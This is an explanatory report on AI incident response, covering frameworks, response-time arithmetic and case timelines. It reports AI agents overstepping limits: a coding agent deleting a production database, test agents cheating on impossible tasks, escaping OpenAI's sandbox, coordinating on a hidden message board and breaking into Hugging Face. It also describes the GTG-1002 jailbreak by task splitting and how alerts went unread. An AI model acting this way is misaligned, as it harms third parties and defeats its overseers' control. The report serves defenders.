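# Machine-speed incident response for AI systems: readiness, runbooks and the governance of downloaded models

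## What counts as an AI incident and how incident response works

Incident response means noticing a harmful event in a computer system, stopping it, finding out what happened and returning the system to safe operation. Companies and governments have done this for decades, mostly against break-ins, malicious software and outages. AI systems complicate this work in two ways. Some take many actions a minute without a person approving each one, so the harm can be complete before anyone responsible reads the first alert. Many organisations also run AI models they downloaded from the internet, did not build and cannot check by reading.

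An AI incident is an event in which someone uses an AI system to cause harm, someone attacks an AI system, or an AI system causes harm by its own behaviour.

### Models, agents and credentials

A distributed AI model is a set of files. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers (often billions) that the developer adjusted during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model over a network. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. A model hub is a site where developers publish model files and others download them. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

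On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model connected to software tools it can operate, such as a web search, a command line, a database or, in an attacker's hands, a password cracker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that agents run in loops, taking one action after another with only occasional human input.

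An agent usually needs a credential to act on anything outside itself. A credential is a password, token or key that lets a person or program use a system. One common type is an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with its commands so that another company's service will accept them. The damage an agent can do depends largely on the credentials it holds or can find. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching outside systems. They also keep logs, time-stamped records of what a system did, because without them responders mostly have to guess what happened.

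### Three kinds of AI incident

The espionage campaign in Anthropic's account is a clear case of an attacker using AI. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and aimed it at about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. To get past the model's training against harmful work, the operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm. The agent then mapped the victims' systems, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected credentials and extracted data.

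Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Only a small number of the attempted intrusions succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret find. These figures come from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can do little to check them. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic later reported finding the same method in every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

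Attackers also target AI systems themselves. The 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters who stole companies' AI API keys from those companies' software vendors. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and probed an identity platform. A single theft can therefore produce both kinds of incident, in this case an attack on the key owner's AI system and an AI-enabled attack on the retail chain.

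Other attacks that Anthropic lists include prompt injection and illicit distillation. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where a model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. Illicit distillation is the unauthorised training of a new model on an existing model's outputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models.

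Harm can also occur without an attacker. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and recent backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token that the company had not realised would allow this.

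The Verge reports that version of events in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, but warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. The extent of the damage is also a little unclear. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss in its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though an AI system generated the entry's text. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

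PocketOS is one of many such cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. According to a Russian news summary, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera's researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, found 344 that concerned companies, and recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of them deletions of data. In nearly all of them, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. Cyera sells products that address this problem, and public reports favour dramatic failures, so the count shows that such incidents recur but is weak evidence of how often they happen per agent in use.

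Official definitions cover AI incidents unevenly. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its list of harms, which the research site beSpacific reproduces, includes injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if harm is only possible.

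The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from computer security. Its main incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident as an event that, "without lawful authority", endangers data or a computer system, or is about to. The danger may be that outsiders read the data, that someone alters it, or that the people who need it lose access. Breaches of law or security policy, and imminent threats of them, also count.

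If a thief has copied an API key but not yet used it, that is already an incident under NIST's definition, while under the OECD's it looks more like a hazard. The PocketOS case plainly meets the OECD's definition but fits NIST's awkwardly, because the agent's token was valid and nobody broke in. All seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues give begin with an attacker. A response team is safer combining the wider part of each definition and acting on imminent danger without waiting for evidence of an intruder.

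Japan's AI Safety Institute observes in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) that ordinary security monitoring often detects an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident, and that only later analysis points to the AI system. This is a good reason for organisations to build on their existing response process.

### The stages of a response

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases. In the 2025 revision, Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle with the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework because its assumptions no longer held. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves much of the organisation.

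| Function | What the organisation does | Corresponding phase in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policy, roles and authority | Preparation |
| Identify | Works out its risks and feeds lessons back into its plans | Preparation; post-incident activity |
| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | Preparation |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises | Detection and analysis |
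| Respond | Acts on a detected incident | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | Restores the affected systems and operations | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Only Detect, Respond and Recover are part of the incident response itself, while the other three run all the time and prepare for it. Many practitioners still think in terms of the older phases, and the Japanese institute organises its guide around them.

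Within the response, four terms come up constantly:

- Detection is finding signs of a possible attack or failure and analysing them until someone can declare an incident.
- Containment is stopping the incident from spreading, before anyone has removed its cause.
- Eradication is removing whatever would let the incident resume, such as malicious software, hijacked accounts and the weaknesses that the attacker exploited.
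- Recovery is restoring systems to normal operation and confirming that they are clean and working.

Monitoring tools produce far more suspicious events than people can read, so software filters them and someone checks those that remain against incident criteria set in advance. The team estimates each incident's severity and ranks it against other open incidents, since Nelson and colleagues advise against handling them in order of arrival. The team then investigates, informs the people who need to know, and contains and eradicates the incident. Some containment can be automatic, for example when security software quarantines a malicious file.

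In practice these activities overlap. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Banning an account cuts off the attacker's use of the model, but only the victims could close the back doors in their own networks and replace the stolen passwords.

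PocketOS went through the same stages, but almost the entire response was recovery, because by the time anyone could have noticed the deletion there was nothing left to contain. Nelson and colleagues give only one safeguard under Protect a high priority for incident response, which is that the organisation creates, protects, maintains and tests backups. PocketOS had recent backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted.

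### Plans, playbooks and runbooks

Organisations document their preparations at several levels of detail, and people in the field use the names for these documents loosely. An incident response plan is the broadest. Nelson and colleagues describe it as the roadmap for an organisation's whole response capability, including the resources and management support it needs. A playbook sets out the steps for people to take in a particular scenario, such as ransomware or a stolen account. A runbook is narrower and more mechanical. It lists the actions for one kind of incident in order, and gives each action a trigger, an owner and a time limit.

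Suppose an AI API key leaks. The plan would authorize the on-call engineer to cut off access to an AI service without asking a director. The playbook would give the general steps for handling a leaked key, which are to revoke it, check what it was used for and warn the provider. The runbook would specify that if the key shows activity from an unfamiliar network address, the on-call engineer revokes it within five minutes and then exports the usage log. This level of detail matters most in the middle of the night, when a tired engineer can follow a runbook more easily than interpret a plan.

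### When the thing that failed is a model

When conventional software fails, responders can usually reproduce the failure by rerunning the input that caused it. They then trace the defect in the code, patch it, and run the same input again to confirm the fix. Microsoft argues on its security blog that AI breaks this routine. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it typically picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A prompt that produced a harmful answer can therefore produce a harmless one when it is run again.

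Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 200 attempts, and each attempt is independent. A responder who tries the question 20 times has about a 90 percent chance (0.995²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. Yet if users ask the question 100,000 times a day, the model will give about 500 dangerous answers daily. After a fix, the team would need roughly 600 clean attempts in a row to claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 200. A single passed test is weak evidence that a repair worked, which is why Microsoft recommends sustained testing and monitoring after each one.

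There may also be no faulty line of code to find. Bad behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's input and the documents the system retrieved. The Japanese AI Safety Institute adds that outside services may contribute. It also says containment can be difficult. Responders are used to isolating a server or an account, but with an agent they may not know which component to isolate, so they shut down the whole system and much of the business that depends on it.

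Scale makes all of this worse because every session runs on the same weights and behind the same filters, so they all share the same weaknesses. A gap in a safety classifier, the program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

Still, the differences between AI incidents and ordinary software failures are easy to exaggerate. Conventional programs also have intermittent faults, and many AI incidents have ordinary causes. The PocketOS agent's token allowed too much, which is clear without knowing why the agent deleted a volume. Cyera estimates, according to the РИАМО summary, that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company cases. This control limits permissions and requires no insight into the model. Microsoft also holds that most established incident response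 principles still apply, including putting one person clearly in command and stopping the harm before the investigation is complete.

Any organisation that relies on these systems has to ask whether it can respond quickly enough and whether it can trust the models it has downloaded. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and at its peak the espionage agent made thousands of requests, often several per second, but detection, triage and containment mostly cannot proceed until a person has read something and made a decision. On trust, one of the example incidents in Nelson and colleagues is a vendor whose compromised software reaches its customers. Compromised model weights can reach customers the same way, and a responder who suspects tampering has to examine billions of numbers without source code to explain them.

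## Why AI incidents can outrun human response

Some AI incidents, like the PocketOS deletion, are over before anyone can respond. Most last longer, and the damage then depends on how quickly someone stops them. The response cycle is the time from the first harmful action to the moment it stops. It is the sum of five delays:

response cycle = detect + page + understand + decide + act

Nobody can respond to an incident until a monitoring tool or a person detects a sign of trouble and the alert reaches someone who can do something about it. That person then has to understand what is happening, decide to stop it (or find someone with the authority to decide) and act, for example by revoking a credential.

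### How harm grows during the response

Here are two invented teams, one well prepared and one that the incident catches at night without a plan.

| Delay | Prepared team | Unprepared team |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Page | 5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Understand | 10 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Decide | 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Act | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 5.5 hours |

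If an intruder copies data at a steady rate, the harm grows in proportion to time, so a team that takes eleven times as long to stop the copying loses eleven times as much data.

The gap is far larger when harm grows exponentially. Suppose an intruder starts with one compromised system and the number doubles every 30 minutes, so that after t minutes there are 2^(t/30). The prepared team would face 2 compromised systems, while the unprepared team, arriving after eleven doublings, would face 2,048. Each half hour saved, from any delay, halves the number of compromised systems a team faces. If the unprepared team cut only its paging delay, from 90 minutes to 5, it would face about 290.

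Real networks rarely allow such growth. At that rate, an intruder would control all 500 machines in a company after about four and a half hours, but the spread slows well before then because the intruder keeps reaching machines it already controls. Companies also divide their networks into segments, a stolen password works on only some systems, and each new machine is another chance to set off an alarm. Most intruders want a particular database and follow a path towards it rather than trying to take every machine. The doubling model therefore fits data theft poorly, though it fits self-copying malicious software reasonably well.

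### Where the speed comes from

An AI-driven incident can be fast in four different ways, which put pressure on different parts of the response cycle.

Single steps in an attack can take only seconds. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, describes an intrusion in which the attacker listed the tables in a database and began copying one of them eight seconds later. A human intruder with a prepared command and some luck could perhaps match that once. Only an automatic control can intervene between steps this close together.

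Many agents can also work in parallel. Anthropic found that the operators of GTG-1002, its name for the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, ran instances of Claude Code in groups, with a separate working context for each target. The agents could survey several organisations at once, so no single agent had to be quick. Parallel work can also hide an attack. In the Sysdig case, the intruder sent 12 requests to a cloud service in 22 seconds through 11 network addresses, so an alarm that counts requests per address would miss them.

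An agent moves from one phase of an attack to the next without resting or deliberating, while human intruders stop to read results, hand over to colleagues and sleep. According to Anthropic, the GTG-1002 agents kept their context across sessions spanning several days and documented their work as they went, so the operators could resume a campaign without reconstructing it. Defenders mostly lack this continuity. Lee's *Own AI Securely with SANS* cites a 2024 survey in which most security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, had only two to ten full-time analysts. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each with no holidays, so the smallest of these teams cannot always have someone on duty.

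Finally, one fault can repeat across many users, so an incident can be widespread even if no individual attack is fast. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported in its *Threat Hunting Report* that a North Korea-linked group had inserted a malicious component into 131 software packages for building AI applications. Another group compromised more than 300 software components in one day. Every organisation that installed any of these then needed its own response, even if it did not know it was affected.

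Attackers also move quickly on published software weaknesses. For weaknesses with a released working demonstration of an attack, CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of that release. An organisation that takes a week to install updates would finish after most of that exploitation had happened.

### Breakout times and the 27-second record

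The most quoted number about attack speed is 27 seconds, from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, published in February. It is a breakout time, which is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, gave essentially this definition in an interview quoted in SecureLogix's *Fifty-one seconds to breach*, when the record was 51 seconds. In its executive summary, CrowdStrike calls 27 seconds the fastest "eCrime" case on record, meaning an intrusion by criminals rather than a state.

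The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, more than sixty times the record. CrowdStrike describes this as 65 percent faster than 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. Lee cites CrowdStrike data from 2023, with an average of 79 minutes and a record of around seven. Since then the record has fallen to about a fifteenth of what it was and the average to a little over a third, so the records alone would give an exaggerated idea of how fast the typical intrusion is changing. CrowdStrike gave no newer average when it announced its August report, but it described one group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

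The fastest breakout time CrowdStrike reported was 27 seconds, measured from when the intruder was already inside. EY, a consultancy, misstates this record as the time an AI attack now takes to breach an organisation's defences. CrowdStrike says AI is accelerating attackers in general, but its announcement does not attribute the 27-second case to an AI agent.

The 29-minute average also has problems. It comes from intrusions that CrowdStrike's own analysts observed, and CrowdStrike sells the defences it recommends against them. The average also excludes attacks that stalled on the first machine, because breakout time is measured only when an intruder reaches a second. It is still the more useful number for planning. A team with a 30-minute response cycle would respond at about the moment an average criminal intruder reached a second machine, while the unprepared team would respond five hours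 after that.

### The claim that AI attacks 47 times faster

In a 2025 document published by the SANS Institute, which sells security training, Lee gave a more dramatic ratio, writing that AI-driven attacks run "conservatively" 47 times faster than historical averages. *The Role of AI in Cybersecurity*, which Hodgert wrote for SANS, repeats the number as a comparison with human averages and does not show how Lee reached it. SANS also displays the number on a page about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

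Lee explains how he derived the ratio of 47, but his arithmetic is wrong. He takes the AI time from a test in which NodeZero, an automated attack tool from Horizon3, gained full administrative control in about 60 seconds. His human benchmark is 60 to 79 minutes, and the upper figure is CrowdStrike's 2023 average. These times give a ratio of 60 to 79, but Lee gives 120 to 158, which would require the tool to finish in 30 seconds. He then says he halved these values to be cautious and got 47, but halving them gives 60 to 79 again.

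Even with the arithmetic corrected, the comparison would be invalid because the two figures measure different things. The Horizon3 figure measures how long a tool took to gain higher privileges in a test. The CrowdStrike figure measures how long real intruders, who also had automated tools, took to reach another machine, including any time they spent looking around, waiting or doing something else. With CrowdStrike's 2025 average in place of the 2023 one, the same method would give a ratio of 29, which would mean that AI's advantage had shrunk by more than half in two years, an implausible result.

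Lee also cites MIT research in which AI agents chained attack steps together in seconds to minutes, where human operators took hours. AI may well be much faster at particular steps, but Lee's evidence cannot support a single multiplier, and a team should not use 47 to set its time limits.

### Two intrusions with timings

Real cases are slower than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's full report on GTG-1002 gives timings for two example operations. In one, the agent took one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness, write code to exploit it and enter the network. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In the other, the agent took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, extract password data, create a hidden account and sort what it had taken. Human review took five to twenty minutes.

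The human work had shrunk to minutes, but the operations still lasted hours. A victim able to respond within an hour could have interrupted either operation. The agent also kept inventing credentials, which slowed the campaign because the operators had to check its claims.

The peak request rate is a poor guide to any of this. Anthropic first put it at thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day. The corrected rate still counts every small query the agent made, and a network scan can consist of thousands of them. Anthropic, which sells AI models, also recommends using AI as part of the defence.

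Sysdig's case has the more precise timeline. On 10 May 2026, an intruder exploited a known weakness to break into a server running marimo, a browser-based programming notebook. The timeline below shows Clark's timestamps as time since the first connection.

| Time since first connection | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0 min | Connected to the notebook server |
| 30 s | Began searching for credentials |
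| 62 min 47 s | First used a stolen cloud access key |
| 63 min 8 s | Requested a stored login key for another machine |
| 66 min 46 s | Logged in to the gateway to the internal network |
| 68 min 39 s | Sent the last command to copy the database |

Clark writes that the attack took under an hour, but his timestamps add up to almost 69 minutes. About 48 of those minutes passed between the end of the notebook session and the first use of the stolen cloud key, a pause Clark does not really explain. The last phase, in which the intruder opened eight sessions on the gateway and copied the database, took 113 seconds.

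The time available for a response therefore depends on which event the defenders notice first. If an alert had fired when the intruder searched for credentials, the team would have had about an hour to revoke the cloud keys, without which the rest of the attack could not have proceeded in this form. If the first alert had come from the cloud service, the team would have had six minutes. If the team had noticed only the gateway login, it would have had less than two minutes.

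Clark attributes the later part of the intrusion to an AI agent, based on the commands. The intruder tried to copy a table that is not in any release of the application the database seemed to belong to, apparently guessing from its name. A comment in Chinese, roughly "see what else we can do", appeared among commands in English. The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it, and the intruder reused values from earlier results.

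This evidence is fairly persuasive overall, but the argument from speed is weaker. Clark describes the tempo as sub-second in one place and as one block of commands every ten seconds in another. Eight sessions in 113 seconds fits the second description much better. Sysdig also sells detection software for this kind of attack, and nobody outside the attacker's side has seen the model at work.

### What the UK's simulated networks measure

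The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no security product to sell, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, *The Last Ones*, imitates a company network. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

The model runs as an agent with standard hacking tools. The testers group the steps into nine milestones and allow up to 100 million tokens per run, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A token is the small unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes, so the cap limits how much work the model can do.

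AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested a month later, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed the institute's second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

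The 20 hours is an estimate of human working time, and AISI plotted the models' progress against the number of tokens they used rather than elapsed time. The results therefore do not measure how many minutes a defender would have. They do show that a model can complete a long attack without human direction, which removes the waiting between phases.

The ranges also had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alerts. AISI had also given it initial access to the network. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

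*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems in another set of ranges, found that they could exploit real web weaknesses, move through networks resembling a company's and alter their malicious files to get past the defences on a machine. But they missed less obvious ways in, performed inconsistently from run to run and struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in. When defences put them under pressure, they also left warning signs that responders need.

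Still, a result like this goes out of date quickly. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The paper also concludes that attackers can now break into a weakly defended network autonomously without one of the few closed models, whose developers control access. If so, a model's developer can't always end an attack by banning an account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

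### Unread alerts and repeated attempts

A good objection to the idea that AI outruns people is that often nobody has started responding. In the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, according to SANS, alerts fired over a weekend, some days after the first probing, but at too low a severity to page anyone on call. A faster analyst would have made no difference, because no analyst was looking. In terms of the formula, most of the delay was in paging, which a company can shorten by changing its alert rules.

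AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, when agents acted beyond their assigned task during a comparison of two ranges that involved seven models and 122 runs in total. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI said active monitoring, which it now plans to introduce, would have revealed the behaviour. If a specialist institute that tests dangerous capabilities can run agents without active monitoring, ordinary companies can too.

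This objection is right about where many organisations should start, but parallel and persistent attacks can strain a response even when each step is slow and every alert reaches someone. Suppose one analyst needs 20 minutes to understand an intrusion, and ten begin at once. The analyst will not start on the last one for three hours, even if every intruder moves at a human pace. CrowdStrike finds that investigative leads triggered by AI agents are growing at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by people. Many will be harmless, but someone still has to spend time investigating each one.

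Repetition also makes up for unreliability. GTG-1002 needed to succeed against only a few of its targets. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's first test, and the attempts are independent, five attempts have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success. This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. In a monitored network, each failed attempt can raise an alert, so defenders also get up to five chances to respond, provided that someone reads the early alerts.

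## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion unfolded and was stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Both companies have since published timelines that show fairly precisely when someone could have stopped the agents and what people did instead.

Hugging Face published the earliest account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It followed on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI released its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. All times here are in UTC.

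The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents given one of these tasks looked for a way to cheat.

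The agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal software service, set up a base on a third party's server, and entered Hugging Face using exposed credentials and weaknesses in how it processes datasets.

### OpenAI's warnings in May and June

The software service was JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI ran its own copy so that isolated agents could install software packages without connecting to the internet. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board.

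By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. That day, agents in an unrelated run wrote to Hugging Face with user credentials they had found online, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. Around then, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed the message-board activity and the disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed.

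This may have been the most valuable warning, because OpenAI next began training the persistent model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of that training to 11 June, sixteen days after the agents first got out. The model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there. OpenAI later reviewed one training run behind the model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply as training went on. If someone had closed the message board in May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn to use one.

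The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. The responders got much of the diagnosis right, tracing the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

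OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack things, so signs of hacking looked like the test working as intended. The responders had detected the problem and understood a good part of it within a day, but the response failed when they had to decide what to do.

### The takedown and the restart

The agents kept their administrator access for another week. From 29 June they could run their own commands inside Artifactory, and late on 4 July their activity overloaded the service, causing it to fail. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an account and several scripts that should not have been there, and this time they declared a security incident. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running five and a half hours later.

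This was a competent technical response to an alarm that the agents had set off by accident. If they had put less load on the service, it might have kept running and nobody would have investigated. OpenAI also blocked the vulnerable functions, stopped giving new research workloads a shared credential and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. It resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which used folder names instead of file contents. OpenAI had repaired a flaw in the service but had not changed the models, and it gave them the same kind of task in much the same environment.

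An internal team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating with each other when they were deciding whether to restart.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs and used different flaws. An earlier stop would probably have exposed the administrator access a week sooner, but OpenAI did discover it on 5 July and still restarted the evaluations two days later. To prevent the intrusion, someone would also have had to treat the agents' behaviour as a reason to keep the evaluations off.

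### The weekend at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. At 04:38 the next morning, a Saturday, agents got a Hugging Face production system to return confidential data, including credentials. These were on the message board 26 minutes later. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the company's workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets.

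The agents then moved on to clusters, which are groups of machines under one control system. According to OpenAI, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's 27 July document, puts the decisive step at 22:43 on Saturday, while OpenAI puts it around midnight. By Hugging Face's timeline, the agents gained this access in less than seven hours. OpenAI's longer interval runs until early Sunday, when the agents also showed that they could change the clusters, not only read from them.

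Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze gives the daily counts.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
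| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, securing further access and cleaning up |
| Total | 17,613 | |

The counts add up to the published total. On Saturday the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds, and the true rate was probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. But this was the combined rate for hundreds of agents. If 700 of them had shared Saturday's actions equally, each would have taken about 11 that day.

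Most of these actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the Hugging Face timeline, told Fortune that the agents had run every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the attack duration it had stated. The recovered campaign lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside the company's systems.

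Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools raised alerts during this time, according to noze, but nobody had upgraded their severity or connected them in time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that automatic controls had blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Security software often logs a blocked attempt as informational because the control worked, but repeated attempts of the same kind over several days are good evidence that someone is looking for a gap. Kaspersky sells security products, but its account is consistent with Hugging Face's own.

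The company caught the intrusion when a language model that sorts its security alerts linked several of them. In its disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, it said it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, or Sunday at the earliest. Hugging Face cut the agents' access on Monday. If it also noticed them that day, containment took at most about 14 hours, and most of the two-and-a-half-day intrusion had passed before anyone responded.

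The security team then closed the weaknesses, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Commercial AI models had earlier refused to help analyse the attack. The team reported the intrusion to the police and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, when it still did not know which model was behind the attack. It also changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

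The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the benchmark challenges, and that no public models were affected. OpenAI's list is longer and includes commands run on 41 workers and downloads of four private code repositories. The two accounts are compatible because the code and internal credentials belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers.

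### The alert on 19 July

Hugging Face had shut the agents out, but OpenAI had still not noticed that its agents were attacking anyone. Its next alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, almost six days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

These intervals come from the event table in OpenAI's report, except for the 13 hours, which is the company's own summary.

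| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory (26 June, 20:15) | Responders open a security incident (5 July, 19:50) | 8 days 23 h 35 min |
| Rebuilt Artifactory comes online (6 July, 01:16) | Agents reach the internet (8 July, 00:06) | 1 day 22 h 50 min |
| Agents reach the internet (8 July, 00:06) | Decisive alert at OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | 11 days 11 h 57 min |
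| Hugging Face system first returns confidential data (11 July, 04:38) | First command on a Hugging Face worker (11 July, 16:07) | 11 h 29 min |
| First command on a worker (11 July, 16:07) | Administrator-level access in several clusters (early 12 July) | Under 13 h |
| Decisive alert at OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | First evaluation runs stopped (19 July, 17:37) | 5 h 34 min |

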